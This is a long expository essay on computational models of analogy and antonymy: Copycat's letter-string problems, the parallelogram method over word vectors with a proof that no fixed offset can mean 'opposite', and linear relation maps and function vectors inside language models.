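Hofstadter and Mitchell intend the letters to stand for other things. The successor relation is an idealised version of any relation between different things, such as "parent of" or "employed by", and a run like abc stands for a family or a workplace. *Sameness* and *opposite* can be taken literally, since both are already universal concepts. Hofstadter and Mitchell left out the shapes and sounds of letters, the words that strings might spell, and facts such as t coming eleven letters after i. The alphabet also doesn't wrap around, so Z has no successor.

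### The parts of Copycat

Copycat's permanent knowledge is in the Slipnet, a network of about 60 concepts, including the 26 letters, *successor*, *leftmost*, *group*, *sameness*, the numbers one to five, and *opposite*. Each concept has a node, whose activation measures how relevant the concept currently seems. Activation spreads from a node to its neighbours and then fades. The shorter the link between two nodes, the more easily one concept can slip to the other. Hofstadter and Mitchell therefore treat a concept as a node together with a blurry halo of nearby concepts, and the halo changes with the context.

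Each node also has a fixed number called its conceptual depth, roughly how far the concept is from anything directly visible. In aabc, an a is visible at once, successorship is a little harder to find, and opposition between the two strings is harder still. Deep concepts are harder to activate, but they fade slowly once active, and they resist slipping into others. This ranking sometimes differs from Gentner's, which orders predicates by their form. Copycat gives *first letter of the alphabet*, an attribute, more depth than the relation *successor*, because Hofstadter and Mitchell judged the attribute harder to perceive.

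Many links have labels, and each label is itself a node in the network. The link between *successor* and *predecessor* is labeled *opposite*. In Marshall's diagram of the network, four other pairs share this label: *left* and *right*, *leftmost* and *rightmost*, *first* and *last* in the alphabet, and groups that ascend and groups that descend. When the *opposite* node becomes active, all five links shrink at once. A discovery about direction in a string thus makes it easier to swap *successor* for *predecessor*, even though that swap is not about direction. If *opposite* is inactive, the links stay long and the program rarely exchanges the concepts.

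The Workspace holds the three strings of the problem and the structures the program has built on them so far. Bonds join neighbouring letters, for example as successors. Groups combine bonded letters into one object. Bridges pair an object in abc with an object in the target string, and every bridge lists the concepts it equates. A bridge from the c of abc to the k of ijk uses an identity, since both letters are rightmost. A bridge from aa to kk in the second problem uses one identity, since both are groups of equal letters, and one slippage, from *leftmost* to *rightmost*. The Workspace also holds a rule describing the change from abc to abd.

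Small pieces of code called codelets build all the structures. Marshall counts 24 types. Scout codelets examine a possible structure and estimate its promise, and others then build it or destroy a rival. Some look for any relation at all, while others look for instances of a concept that is active in the Slipnet. Codelets wait in a pool called the Coderack, and each has an urgency value. The program picks the next one at random but favours urgent ones, so it explores many readings at once and promising readings faster. No central procedure directs the search. Codelets activate concepts through what they find, and active concepts add codelets to the pool.

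Temperature, a number from 0 to 100, controls how random these choices are. It starts at 100, falls as the program builds structures that fit together, and rises when they break up. If one object in the Workspace is twice as salient as another, a codelet is twice as likely to work on it at a middling temperature. At a very high temperature the two have nearly equal chances, and at a very low one the codelet nearly always chooses the more salient object. The search therefore starts broad and narrows as the program finds a coherent reading. The final temperature is also a rough score for the answer, where lower is better.

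### From xyz to wyz

If abc changes to abd, what does xyz change to? This resembles the ijk problem, except that z has no successor. *The Role of Computational Temperature in a Computer Model of Concepts* (Mitchell and Hofstadter, 1989) describes one run of the program from start to finish.

Codelets first build successor bonds in both strings and a bridge from c to z, because each is the rightmost letter in its string, and the temperature drops to 76. Then abc becomes a group that ascends from left to right. The program forms the rule "replace the rightmost letter by its successor" and groups xyz the same way. Every bridge now links things with identical descriptions, so the rule applies to xyz unchanged. The temperature is almost zero when the program tries to take the successor of Z and fails.

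The failure sends the temperature back to 100, so weak structures have a chance again and strong ones can break. The bridge from a to x breaks first. Because z caused the failure, the node for Z becomes highly active. Activation spreads from it to *last in the alphabet* and then to *first in the alphabet*, two descriptions that had played no part until then. They make a new bridge possible, from the a of abc to the z of xyz, with *first* slipping to *last* and *leftmost* to *rightmost*. Even then, on most runs, codelets never build this bridge or soon destroy it.

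In this run it survives, and the program reorganises the rest of its reading around it. Codelets rebuild xyz as a group that descends from right to left, starting at z, just as abc ascends from left to right, starting at a. The temperature falls to 60 and keeps falling as the remaining bridges join b to y and c to x. The program then uses the slippages it has made to translate its rule. *Rightmost* becomes *leftmost* and *successor* becomes *predecessor*, so "replace the rightmost letter by its successor" becomes "replace the leftmost letter by its predecessor". The predecessor of x is w, so the answer is wyz.

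The *opposite* node connects these steps. The bridge from a to z uses two links with that label. Building any structure activates the concepts it uses, and *opposite* is a deep concept, so it stays active for a long time. While it is active, the links from *right* to *left* and from *successor* to *predecessor* stay short, which makes the changes that complete the answer much easier. Hofstadter and Mitchell describe the same cascade for ijkk, where the match between aa and kk activates *opposite* first.

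In SME, OPPOSITE(hot, cold) is a statement that needs a matching statement in the target, whereas in Copycat, the concept *opposite* lets two situations count as the same even though each part of one is reversed in the other. SME could match *successor* with *predecessor* by treating both as cases of a broader relation, such as "next to in the alphabet", but that relation alone would not determine whether x should become w or y.

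Copycat's concept of opposition is also very limited. The program can't work out that two concepts are opposites, and its designers entered all five pairs by hand. But unlike a list of word pairs, Copycat uses opposition to guide its search. When it finds one reversal, it becomes more likely to find others, including reversals of a different kind.

### How often the program gives each answer

Copycat makes thousands of random choices in a run, so its answers vary. The 1989 paper reports that it rarely produced wyz and gave three other answers more often. *Analogy-Making as a Complex Adaptive System* (Mitchell, 2001) lists the answers people give.

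| Answer | Description of the change | Copycat in 1989 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| xya | Rightmost letter to its successor, with A after Z | Impossible | Most common |
| xyd | Rightmost letter to d | Common | Some |
| xyz | Every c to d | Common | |
| yyz | Leftmost letter to its successor | Common | |
| wyz | Leftmost letter to its predecessor | Rare | Many find it insightful |
| xyy | Rightmost letter to its predecessor | | Some |
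| xy | Rightmost letter deleted | | Some |

The answer yyz reflects half of the insight, because in its rule *rightmost* has slipped to *leftmost* but *successor* has not changed. An active *opposite* node makes the slip from *successor* to *predecessor* more likely but does not force it. A program with a strict rule for reversing everything would never give yyz.

People's favourite answer can't be compared with the program's, because the designers ruled out a circular alphabet to create the impasse. Other problems allow a fairer comparison. Mitchell ran the program 1,000 times on the problem "if abc becomes abd, what does mrrjjj become?" It answered mrrkkk 705 times, and Marshall reports that most people give either that answer or mrrjjk. It answered mrrjjjj 42 times, which depends on noticing that the groups have lengths 1, 2 and 3 and increasing the last length to 4. The average final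 temperature was lower for mrrjjjj (21) than for mrrkkk (43), so the program rated the rarer answer as better, and many people agree once they see it.

Marshall finds that, across problems, Copycat's frequent answers tend to be people's frequent answers, and its temperatures often match people's judgements of quality. This agreement is modest evidence about how people think, because Copycat's designers built in some of the likeness from the start. Before building the program, they made up thousands of letter-string problems to see what slippages occurred. They also gave concepts such as *opposite* great depth because they had repeatedly found them useful.

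Copycat also makes odd errors on rare occasions, such as grouping r with the two s's in ppqqrrss for no reason. Marshall accepts the strange answers, since a search that never produced them would also miss the creative ones. He objects that Copycat can't identify such answers as strange, or explain why wyz is better than xyd, because it keeps no record of how it reached its answers. Marshall's program, Metacat, adds a memory of past answers and a record of the run, which lets it compare answers and stop repeating the same failures.

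### The dispute with structure mapping

In 1992 David Chalmers, Robert French and Hofstadter criticized models that start from hand-written descriptions, with SME as a main example. They argued that perception can't be separated from the rest of thought, even in principle. If they are right, SME's defenders can't reply that a separate module will one day supply the descriptions. They predicted that hand-coded, rigid representations would "in the long run prove to be a dead end". Hofstadter later complained that a related model by Keith Holyoak and Paul Thagard reduced each real situation to a "tiny, frozen caricature of itself".

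Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998) replied in defense of SME in *Analogy just looks like high level perception*. They agreed that building descriptions and mapping between them affect each other, but denied that this makes the two inseparable. They distinguished three possible arrangements. In the first, perception finishes before mapping begins, which they called a straw man. In the second, the two form a single process with no parts that can be studied separately, which they took to be the view of Chalmers and colleagues. In the third, which they considered the most plausible, separate processes take turns, each using the other's results.

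They also had a program that worked this way. PHINEAS, which Brian Falkenhainer wrote in the 1980s, learns physical theories by analogy and uses SME as one component. In one test it received a description of how temperatures change when a hot brick goes into cold water. It had no theory of heat to explain the change, so it searched its stored examples for similar behaviour and found one in which liquid flows until two pressures are equal. SME carried the explanation over, much as it does with the beaker and the coffee, and PHINEAS created a new process, in effect heat flow. It then had to work out what corresponds to the liquid and its path, so description continued after mapping had begun.

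Forbus and colleagues pointed out that other programs generate many of SME's inputs, that these inputs usually contain irrelevant facts and misleading matches, and that some are far larger than anything in Copycat.

The run on xyz supports part of what Chalmers and colleagues claimed. Reading xyz as ascending from left to right is sensible until someone tries to apply the rule from abc to it. The better description emerged only because the mapping failed, so a model that fixed its descriptions beforehand could not have found it. But this doesn't show that mapping and description are inseparable, and the evidence favours processes that take turns. PHINEAS also revises its account of a situation after a mapping, and within Copycat itself some codelets build groups and others build bridges.

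*The computational modeling of analogy making* (2002) presents a milder form of the 1992 proposal. It starts from the standard stages of recognising a source, mapping it to the target, transferring information, and learning from the result. By this account, Chalmers, French and Hofstadter wanted to add parallel interaction between the parts of this process and mechanisms that build representations while it runs. Forbus and colleagues could accept most of these additions.

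PHINEAS does less to answer the worry about where concepts come from. Its input already described temperatures and their changes, which is most of what one needs to see a resemblance to pressure. Copycat is open to the same objection, because its designers chose its 60 concepts, their depths, and the pairs that count as opposites. The 1989 program was also designed for examples in which exactly one letter changes, and it stated the rule by filling in a fixed template. SME's users describe each situation themselves, whereas Copycat builds its own descriptions from a vocabulary its designers supplied. Copycat's approach is an advance, because the vocabulary stays the same from problem to problem and nobody can tailor it to the answer, but neither program learns its basic concepts from experience.

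### A tiny domain

Forbus and colleagues also objected that Copycat works only with letters. They consider carrying ideas from one field to another the most striking use of analogy, and a model confined to one domain "cannot capture this signature phenomenon". Results from a single small domain might also depend on its peculiarities.

Marshall replies that the letters are only abstract categories with relations between them, so a designer could relabel them as anything. On this view, mrrjjjj is a small cross-domain analogy, because it transfers successorship from the order of letters to the lengths of groups. Robert French's program Tabletop applied a similar design to cups, forks and spoons on a café table.

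The reply is fair about the kind of mapping but barely addresses scale. In the letter world, Copycat never has to search thousands of concepts for the few that matter, which is a large part of seeing a situation in the right terms. It also begins every run in the same state and never adds a concept, so it can't learn a new idea from a problem, as PHINEAS did with heat flow. Mitchell acknowledged in 2001 that nobody had yet shown that such a system would work with a much larger stock of concepts. Language models have that stock, but it is less clear whether they use it as flexibly.

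### What the view asks of a language model

On Hofstadter and Mitchell's view, a relation must first be able to apply where its usual instances are missing. Copycat has no link that makes A the opposite of Z, but it pairs them in this problem because they are at opposite ends of the alphabet. A comparable test of antonymy would use words that are opposites only in a particular setting. For example, a prompt could explain a board game in which players collect shells and feathers, and each shell cancels one feather. A reader who follows the rules can name *feather* as the opposite of *shell* in the game, though no dictionary lists the pair. A model that relied on stored antonyms would not have this pair to retrieve.

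On this view, a relation should also change when the context calls for another reading. If the examples are *hot* and *cold*, *big* and *small*, and *early* and *late*, the query might be *doctor*. No scale has a doctor at one end, so looking for the other end fails, much as looking for the successor of Z does. Someone who answers *patient* has loosened "other end of the scale" to "other side of the relationship", but will still answer *slow* if the query is *fast*. A test of fluidity therefore also needs ordinary queries, because a model that reinterpreted every query would be making the same mistake as answering hjk for ijk.

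On this view, it is not in itself a failure if a model's internal state for *opposite* differs between the prompt about shells and a prompt about temperature, because Copycat's concepts keep a fixed core while their distances from other concepts change with the problem. But presenting the same pairs as a multiple-choice question instead of a list gives no reason to understand *opposite* differently, so even on this view the core of the concept should stay the same.

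## The view that a relation is a direction in a vector space

The designers of the Structure-Mapping Engine and Copycat had to supply the relations these programs use. In 1973, the psychologists Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed a model of analogy that needs no list of relations. It treats concepts as points in a space, and the relation between two concepts as the step from one point to the other. Two pairs of words have the same relation if their steps have the same length and direction, however far apart the pairs are. *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (Chen, Peterson and Griffiths, 2017) points out that, on this view, relations do not have to be learned separately, because the positions of the concepts already contain them. Gentner objected in 1983 that points in a space can barely express relations.

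### The parallelogram

To solve A:B::C:?, the model computes B − A + C and answers with the word closest to that point. Take king:queen::man:? with invented coordinates, where the first number runs from male to female and the second from low to high rank. If *king* is at (−3, 4), *queen* at (2, 4) and *man* at (−3, −2), then

queen − king + man = (2, 4) − (−3, 4) + (−3, −2) = (2, −2).

If *woman* is at (3, −2), the calculation misses it by one unit, but it is still the closest word and therefore the answer. In a perfect case, the four words would be the corners of a parallelogram, which gives the model its name. For a set of pairs, *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) requires a single vector r that satisfies x + r = y for every pair (x, y).

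Rumelhart and Abrahamson tested the model on animal names, with problems such as rat:pig::goat:?. They obtained the positions of the animals by multidimensional scaling, which turns judgements of similarity into distances. The model worked well in this small domain but attracted little further work until 2013, when Tomas Mikolov and colleagues published word2vec. This program learns a vector for each word by predicting which words occur near one another in text. It was not trained on analogies, but the result of *king* − *man* + *woman* was close to the vector for *queen*. An informal explanation is that *he* and *his* are more common near *king* and *man*, while *she* and *her* are more common near *queen* and *woman*, so the two pairs differ in similar ways.

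The problems that Mikolov and colleagues used became a standard benchmark. They fall into 14 categories, including capitals (athens:greece), plurals (banana:bananas) and opposites formed with *un-* (acceptable:unacceptable).

### How much the step contributes

The usual procedure doesn't allow A, B or C as answers. Linzen (2016) allowed them in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, and the word nearest to B − A + C was C itself in 93 per cent of the problems and B in another 5 per cent. Linzen acknowledges that a person would also avoid repeating a word from the question. But the exclusion rule still accounts for some of the success that researchers had attributed to the geometry.

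Linzen also tried ignoring A and B and answering with the nearest neighbour of C. This solved 70 per cent of the plural problems, because *bananas* is already close to *banana*. Subtracting the step instead of adding it, C − (B − A), still solved 45 per cent of them. The full formula always did better than these shortcuts, so the steps carry some information. In the best of three word2vec spaces, it solved 60 per cent of all problems, compared with 24 per cent for the nearest neighbour of C. Reversing every problem should make no difference if the steps are consistent, but it lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points on average, and from 90 to 53 per cent for well-known capitals.

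Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, also found that the method depends on how similar the words already are, and that two better-performing alternatives have the same weakness. They argued against using the method as a benchmark or as a model of linguistic relations.

In 2020, Peterson, Chen and Griffiths compared the parallelogram formula's predictions with 26,265 answers that people gave to 846 open-ended problems. They also tested two shortcuts that Sadler and Shoben had suggested in 1993. One ranks words by their similarity to C alone. The other looks for an answer near C if A is closer to B than to C, and near B otherwise. The formula predicted people's most common answers well, but the shortcuts better accounted for the full range of answers. Peterson and colleagues concluded that the parallelogram may not be a good model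 of how people produce analogies.

The view also has trouble accounting for how people judge analogies. In their 2017 paper, Chen and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how similar the relations in two pairs of words were. They compared the ratings with the cosine between the two steps, which measures how closely the steps' directions match. The cosine predicted the ratings best for relations such as soldier:gun, but didn't predict them at all for contrasts such as old:young. People's ratings also depended on the order of the pairs, whereas the cosine is the same in either order. People who saw angry:smile first and exhausted:run second gave an average rating of 4.76, perhaps because angry people avoid smiling and exhausted people avoid running. In the reverse order the average was 2.36, perhaps because running makes people exhausted but smiling doesn't make them angry.

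### Why no single step can mean "opposite"

The failure on contrasts has a mathematical explanation. Suppose adding some vector v turned every word into its opposite. Then, because antonymy is symmetric, hot + v = cold and cold + v = hot. Substituting the first equation into the second gives hot + 2v = hot, so v = 0, which would give *hot* and *cold* the same vector. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) make this point with *possible* and *impossible* in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, and Todd and colleagues relied on the same symmetry.

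This proof requires the calculation to hit each opposite exactly, whereas the parallelogram method only has to land closer to the right word than to any other. The conclusion still holds. Let w and w′ be a pair of opposites, and let d = w′ − w be the step between them. Starting from w, the calculation lands on w + v, which is at a distance |v| from w and |v − d| from w′. To give the answer w′, it needs

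|v − d|² < |v|², which simplifies to v·d > |d|²/2.

Starting from w′, it lands on w′ + v, at a distance |v| from w′ and |v + d| from w. To give the answer w, it needs

|v + d|² < |v|², which simplifies to v·d < −|d|²/2.

The dot product v·d is a single number that measures how far v goes in the direction of d, and it can't be above a positive threshold and below a negative one. So whatever v is, the method gets at most one of the two directions right for each pair. (The result is the same with cosines instead of distances if all the word vectors have length one.)

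For example, if *big* is at (3, 1) and *small* is at (3, −1), then d = (0, −2) and |d|²/2 = 2. An offset's second coordinate has to be below −1 to lead from *big* to *small*, and above 1 to lead back.

An offset can still work on a list whose pairs all run in the same direction. Mikolov's opposites all go from the plain word to the form with *un-*, so one offset meaning roughly "negate" might work for all of them. Similarly, big:small::hot:cold works if the same offset leads from the upper end of each scale to the lower end. But that offset represents "lower end" rather than "opposite", so it fails when the query is *small*, whose opposite is at the upper end.

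Relations that map many things to one have a similar problem. If Chicago + v = Illinois and Springfield + v = Illinois, then Chicago and Springfield have the same vector. The method can still work when it only has to find the nearest state, but going from state to city has no single answer. In Linzen's tests, accuracy on American cities and states fell from 69 to 17 per cent when the problems were reversed.

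### The loophole

The extended proof assumes that the starting word is a possible answer. If the procedure excludes it, an offset of zero can succeed. For example, if *hot* and *cold* are each other's nearest neighbours, adding a zero offset to *hot* gives *hot* itself, which the procedure excludes, so it returns *cold*. Starting from *cold*, it returns *hot*. A short offset also works if its length is less than half the difference between the distance to the opposite and the distance to the next nearest word.

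An offset can produce the correct answer even when it points away from it. If we add *hot* at (7, 1) and *cold* at (7, −1) to the earlier example, the formula for big:small::cold:? gives (3, −1) − (3, 1) + (7, −1) = (7, −3), which is farther from *hot* than *cold* is. The nearest word is *cold*, which the procedure excludes, so it returns the next nearest, *hot*, which is correct.

The loophole's practical effect depends on how often opposites are nearest neighbours. Opposites tend to be close, but so do synonyms, as the neighbours of *small* in GloVe showed. A high score on opposites with the input words excluded is therefore mainly evidence that opposites are close together. A stricter test would include every pair in both directions and keep the input words as candidates.

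### A mirror instead of a step

The proof rules out a fixed step, but not every simple geometric account of antonymy. One alternative is a reflection that keeps the first coordinate and changes the sign of the second, so that (x, y) becomes (x, −y). It turns *big* (3, 1) into *small* (3, −1) and *small* back into *big*, and it does the same for *hot* and *cold*. Applying it twice returns every word to its starting point, as taking the opposite of an opposite should. A word with no opposite, such as *table*, could have a second coordinate of zero, as in (5, 0), and the reflection would leave it unchanged.

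This rule is a reflection, and it is a linear map, meaning that each output coordinate is a weighted sum of the input coordinates. In matrix form it is

(x, y) → (1·x + 0·y, 0·x − 1·y).

Ishibashi, Sudoh and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection-based Word Attribute Transfer*, tried reflections on real 300-dimensional word vectors. They trained a mirror on 1,354 pairs of antonyms and tested it on 290 others. A single mirror for all words gave no correct answers. When a small network chose a separate mirror for each word, accuracy rose to 29 per cent with word2vec and 34 per cent with GloVe, and words outside the antonym list did not move. An ordinary network without mirrors reached 36 and 37 per cent, but it also moved nearly all the words that should have stayed in place.

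A single reflection cannot map every word to its opposite, because it would need the difference vectors between all pairs of opposites to be parallel. *Big* and *small* would have to differ along the same dimension as *hot* and *cold*, but size and temperature are presumably separate dimensions in a realistic space. A more general linear map could reverse many dimensions at once and leave unchanged those that represent what a word is about.

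General linear maps can fit almost anything. If a set of word vectors is linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others, a linear map can send them to any targets. The hidden states in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 dimensions, so up to 4,096 word vectors can be linearly independent, which is enough for 2,048 pairs of opposites. A linear map is therefore evidence about the relation only if it works on pairs that were not used to build it.

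### Linear maps inside language models

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, found linear maps of this kind in language models. They built on an idea of Paccanaro and Hinton, who had represented relations as matrices around 2000. Given the text "Miles Davis plays the", GPT-J predicts *trumpet*. Call the model's internal vector for *Davis* at a middle layer s, and the final vector from which the model reads off its prediction o. The model computes o from s through many nonlinear steps, but near any particular example s₀ a linear formula approximates the result:

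o ≈ F(s₀) + W(s − s₀) = Ws + b, with b = F(s₀) − Ws₀.

Here F is the model's computation, and W is its Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly. Hernandez and colleagues averaged W and b over eight examples of a relation. They multiplied W by 2.25 for GPT-J because the averaged matrix underestimated the size of the changes.

They tested the result on other subjects in two ways. Faithfulness is the share of subjects for which the map predicts the same next token as the full model. Causality tests whether the model actually uses this structure. The researchers ran the map backwards to work out how to change the vector for Miles Davis so that the model would answer *guitar*, made the change, and checked the model's answer. These are some of the results for GPT-J:

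| Relation | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective to comparative | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Country to capital | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Adjective to antonym | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Star to constellation | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Person to father | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Company to chief executive | 0.06 | 0.31 |

The linear maps matched GPT-J on a majority of subjects for 48 per cent of the 47 relations. On the antonym list, GPT-J gave the expected opposite for about 64 of 100 adjectives, and the map was scored only on those. It agreed with the model about seven times in ten, which guessing can't explain because the list had 95 different answers. A single linear map therefore captures much, but not all, of how GPT-J finds opposites.

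Hernandez and colleagues also tried a pure offset, s + b, which did worse than the full map on every type of relation. The proof about *hot* and *cold* doesn't strictly apply to this offset, because s and o come from different layers, where the same word can have different vectors. It doesn't apply to function vectors either, because researchers add them at one layer and later layers transform the result.

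Offsets do badly on a model's internal vectors partly because these vectors record a lot besides meaning, such as a word's spelling. Feucht and colleagues filtered the hidden states of Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) through the weights of 80 attention heads that copy the meanings of words. On analogies such as athens:greece::beijing:china, the filter raised the accuracy of the parallelogram method from 47 to 80 per cent. Wrong answers were often words from the problem itself, so Feucht and colleagues evidently didn't exclude these words, and the accuracy doesn't depend on that loophole. Because of the proof, they didn't expect the method to work on opposites, with or without the filter.

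How linear a relation looks also depends on the model and the measurement. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) regard the Jacobian as a crude approximation and instead train a linear probe to reproduce the model's answer probabilities. For questions about whether a sentence is in the past, present or future tense, the probe matched Llama 3.1 8B much more closely than the smaller Gemma 2 2B. The effect of rewording the question varied. The researchers didn't test antonyms.

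### Which relations become linear

A linear map works well for capitals but badly for chief executives. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) traced much of the difference to the training data. They studied GPT-J and two OLMo models, whose training text is public. For 25 factual relations, they counted how often each subject and its object occurred together in the training text, and fitted the maps of Hernandez and colleagues. For OLMo, they did this at eight stages of training.

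Causality correlated more strongly with how often subject and object occurred together (0.82) than with the frequency of either one alone. A relation generally had a nearly perfect linear map once its pairs had occurred together about 1,000 times on average in the larger OLMo model, 2,000 times in GPT-J, and 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo model. In the OLMo models, this held no matter how early in training the pairs reached that number. A model can answer questions about a relation correctly without having a good linear map for it. Given five examples, the larger OLMo model named a star's constellation correctly 84 per cent of the time, but causality was only 44 per cent. These pairs occurred together about 21 times on average.

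Merullo and colleagues left linguistic relations for later work, so whether the pattern holds for antonyms is an open question. Opposites co-occur far more often than chance would predict, so if the pattern holds, common opposites should have good linear maps and rare ones poor maps. A good map would then be evidence about the familiarity of the pairs as much as about the relation. The correlation doesn't show whether frequent pairs teach a model individual associations or give it enough evidence to learn the relation properly.

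Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues favour an explanation based on the subject in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (October 2026). They put entities into the neutral prompt "... is known for" and used averaged Jacobians to estimate what the model was ready to output about each one. They then checked how highly this estimate ranked the answer the model gave when asked about a specific relation. Across 28 relations in OLMo 3 (7 billion parameters), the ranking correlated at 0.74 with the faithfulness of the linear maps, although the estimate used no information about the relation. They conclude that linear decoding depends largely on what the subject's vector already contains. For example, a country's capital is prominent in the country's vector, but the name of a person's father is usually not prominent in the person's vector.

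They excluded adjectives, since "hot is known for" makes little sense, but a similar account is plausible for antonyms. If *cold* is already prominent in the model's vector for *hot*, a linear map can extract it, and the map's success would show a strong association between the two words. Association alone can't explain that success, because the maps for comparatives and superlatives also start from adjectives but retrieve different words, so each map must at least select the right kind of associated word.

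### What makes an analogy good

*Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, first posted in March 2026) argues that the parallelogram might describe what makes an analogy good, even if people and models don't produce analogies by vector arithmetic. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues suspected that the parallelogram had done badly in 2020 because people are not very good at producing analogies, and that people might still recognise a good one.

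Liu and colleagues gave the same 846 problems to six language models: GPT-5-mini, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1, two sizes of Qwen3, and Gemma 3. Each model answered each problem 40 times, ten for each of four phrasings. They also recruited 390 people to rate completed analogies from 1 to 7 for how well the relation between C and D matched the one between A and B. They excluded the 13 per cent of raters who failed most of their attention checks, as well as answers that only one person or one model had given. The raters judged 4,048 analogies, based on the 588 problems whose type of relation was known.

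Five of the six models received higher average ratings than people:

| Model | Average rating compared with people |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | +0.18 |
| o4-mini | +0.17 |
| Qwen3-235B | +0.15 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.13 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.08 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.006 (not significant) |

These gains are small on a seven-point scale, but the models sometimes found answers that no person had given. Of 1,869 such answers, 217 received higher ratings than the best human answer to the same problem. For enigma:puzzlement::explosion:?, the models' answer *shock* scored 6.38, while the best human answer, *chaos*, scored 5.62.

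The gap between people and models was close to zero on contraries. Given happy:sad::black:?, nearly all of them answered *white*. Contraries are so easy that the ratings can't show much about whether people and models understand the relation differently.

Liu and colleagues next tested what predicted the models' advantage. For each answer, they measured how closely the directions of B − A and D − C matched in GloVe. The more the models' answers exceeded people's on this measure, the larger the models' advantage in the ratings (standardised coefficients of 0.21 and 0.23 in two analyses). Using rarer words also predicted a larger advantage. Similarity to C did not, and in one analysis it predicted a slightly smaller one.

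The models' advantage vanished in a comparison of only the most common answer to each problem from people and from each model. No model was significantly better than people, and Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B were slightly worse. People's most common answers made up 64 per cent of their responses, compared with 85 per cent for the models, so the models' advantage had come mainly from giving fewer weak answers. Even among the most common answers, those that fitted the parallelogram better tended to receive higher ratings.

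As in 2020, similarity to C predicted people's and models' answers better overall than the parallelogram did. But this comparison used the answers' average rank in a list of 2.2 million words, and a few extreme misses dominate such an average. Among each rule's top-ranked candidates, the parallelogram found more of the answers that people and models gave.

Liu and colleagues also adjusted GloVe to fit the parallelogram better, using 4,422 pairs of related words. They removed any pair that appeared in the answers they were testing. The share of human answers that the formula predicted exactly rose from 4.8 to 9.8 per cent, and its correlation with the ratings rose from 0.16 to 0.24. This strengthens the claim that people prefer parallelogram-like analogies, but a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in ratings. Most of what people like about an analogy must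 come from something else, or from something GloVe represents badly.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the models' good answers came from parallelograms in their own internal vectors. They took vectors from every fourth layer of the four open models and measured the same alignment. Alignment in GloVe predicted the ratings with a coefficient of 0.193, compared with 0.094 for Gemma-3-27B's own vectors and between 0.033 and 0.041 for those of the other three models. The predictions were weaker still when the vectors came from a full analogy instead of isolated words. A model can therefore give answers that form good parallelograms in GloVe without having similarly regular parallelograms in its own vectors.

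This comparison may underestimate how well the parallelogram works inside the models, because it used their hidden states unfiltered. Feucht and colleagues found that the parallelogram works much better in Llama 2 after filtering. Applying such a filter to the four models would show whether the regularity is missing or only hidden among other information. The proof would still apply to antonyms, so even a perfect filter could not reduce "opposite" to adding one fixed vector.

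## The view that models hold reusable functions for relations

In 2023, two groups found that a single vector, placed in the middle layers of a language model, can make the model produce opposites for many different words. By contrast, no single offset in a space of word vectors can turn every word into its opposite. Todd and colleagues called the middle-layer vector a function vector and compared it to a function reference in programming. A program can store such a reference, pass it around and apply it to any input, although the reference contains none of the function's instructions. On this view, the procedure for finding opposites is in the model's weights, and the examples in a prompt produce the vector that triggers it.

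Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed much the same idea in a paper that appeared on the same day. They write T for the model, S for the examples in the prompt and x for the query, and split in-context learning into two parts:

T([S, x]) = f(x; θ), with θ = A(S).

The first part, A, compresses the examples into a task vector θ that doesn't depend on the query. The second part, f, applies θ to the query without using the examples again. Neither claim is obvious, because attention heads in every layer can read both the examples and the query.

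### Testing the idea with activation patching

Both groups used activation patching, in which a researcher runs a model on one prompt, copies an internal value, and puts it into a run on a different prompt. If the answer changes, the value affects what the model does. A probe gives weaker evidence, because it can detect information in a model's internal state that the model never uses.

Hendel and colleagues gave a model examples such as *happy* → *sad*, followed by an irrelevant query (*plum*) and an arrow. They copied the vector at the final arrow after a middle layer and called it θ. Then they gave the model a new word and an arrow, with no examples, and replaced the arrow's vector at the same layer with θ. The irrelevant query keeps information about the new word out of θ, and the second prompt has no examples for the later layers to use.

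Across 18 tasks and seven models, this procedure kept about 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy the models reached with examples. With only the word and the arrow, accuracy was between 10 and 20 per cent. On antonyms, GPT-J scored 43 per cent with neither examples nor a task vector, 68 per cent with the vector, and 78 per cent with examples. The other six models scored 19 to 37 per cent with neither, 68 to 76 per cent with the vector, and 70 to 82 per cent with examples.

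GPT-J started at 43 per cent on antonyms, but below 20 per cent on most other tasks and at zero on several. It is evidently natural for a model to write an opposite after a word and an arrow, which fits the antonymy bias that Cao and colleagues described. The vector therefore added only 25 percentage points on antonyms, compared with 88 on turning a present-tense verb into its *-ing* form.

In another experiment, Hendel and colleagues left the examples in place but inserted the vector of a different task, and the model mostly followed the vector. With examples of present and past tense but the vector for *-ing* forms, it gave the *-ing* form 95 per cent of the time. In two other such conflicts, it followed the vector in 77 and 78 per cent of cases.

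### How to extract a function vector

Todd and colleagues began in a similar way. They averaged the residual stream at the last token over a set of antonym prompts, then added that average at layer 12 of GPT-J while the model processed a new word with no examples. GPT-J gave the expected opposite 24.3 per cent of the time. The residual stream also contains much information unrelated to the task, so they looked for the attention heads that carry the task information. Their method has five steps.

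The first step records what each head normally does on the task. GPT-J processes 100 antonym prompts, each with ten pairs and a query such as *tall*. Todd and colleagues use only prompts that the model answers correctly. For head j in layer ℓ, they average the output a_ℓj at the last token over this set of prompts P:

ā_ℓj = (1/|P|) Σ a_ℓj(p), summed over the prompts p in P.

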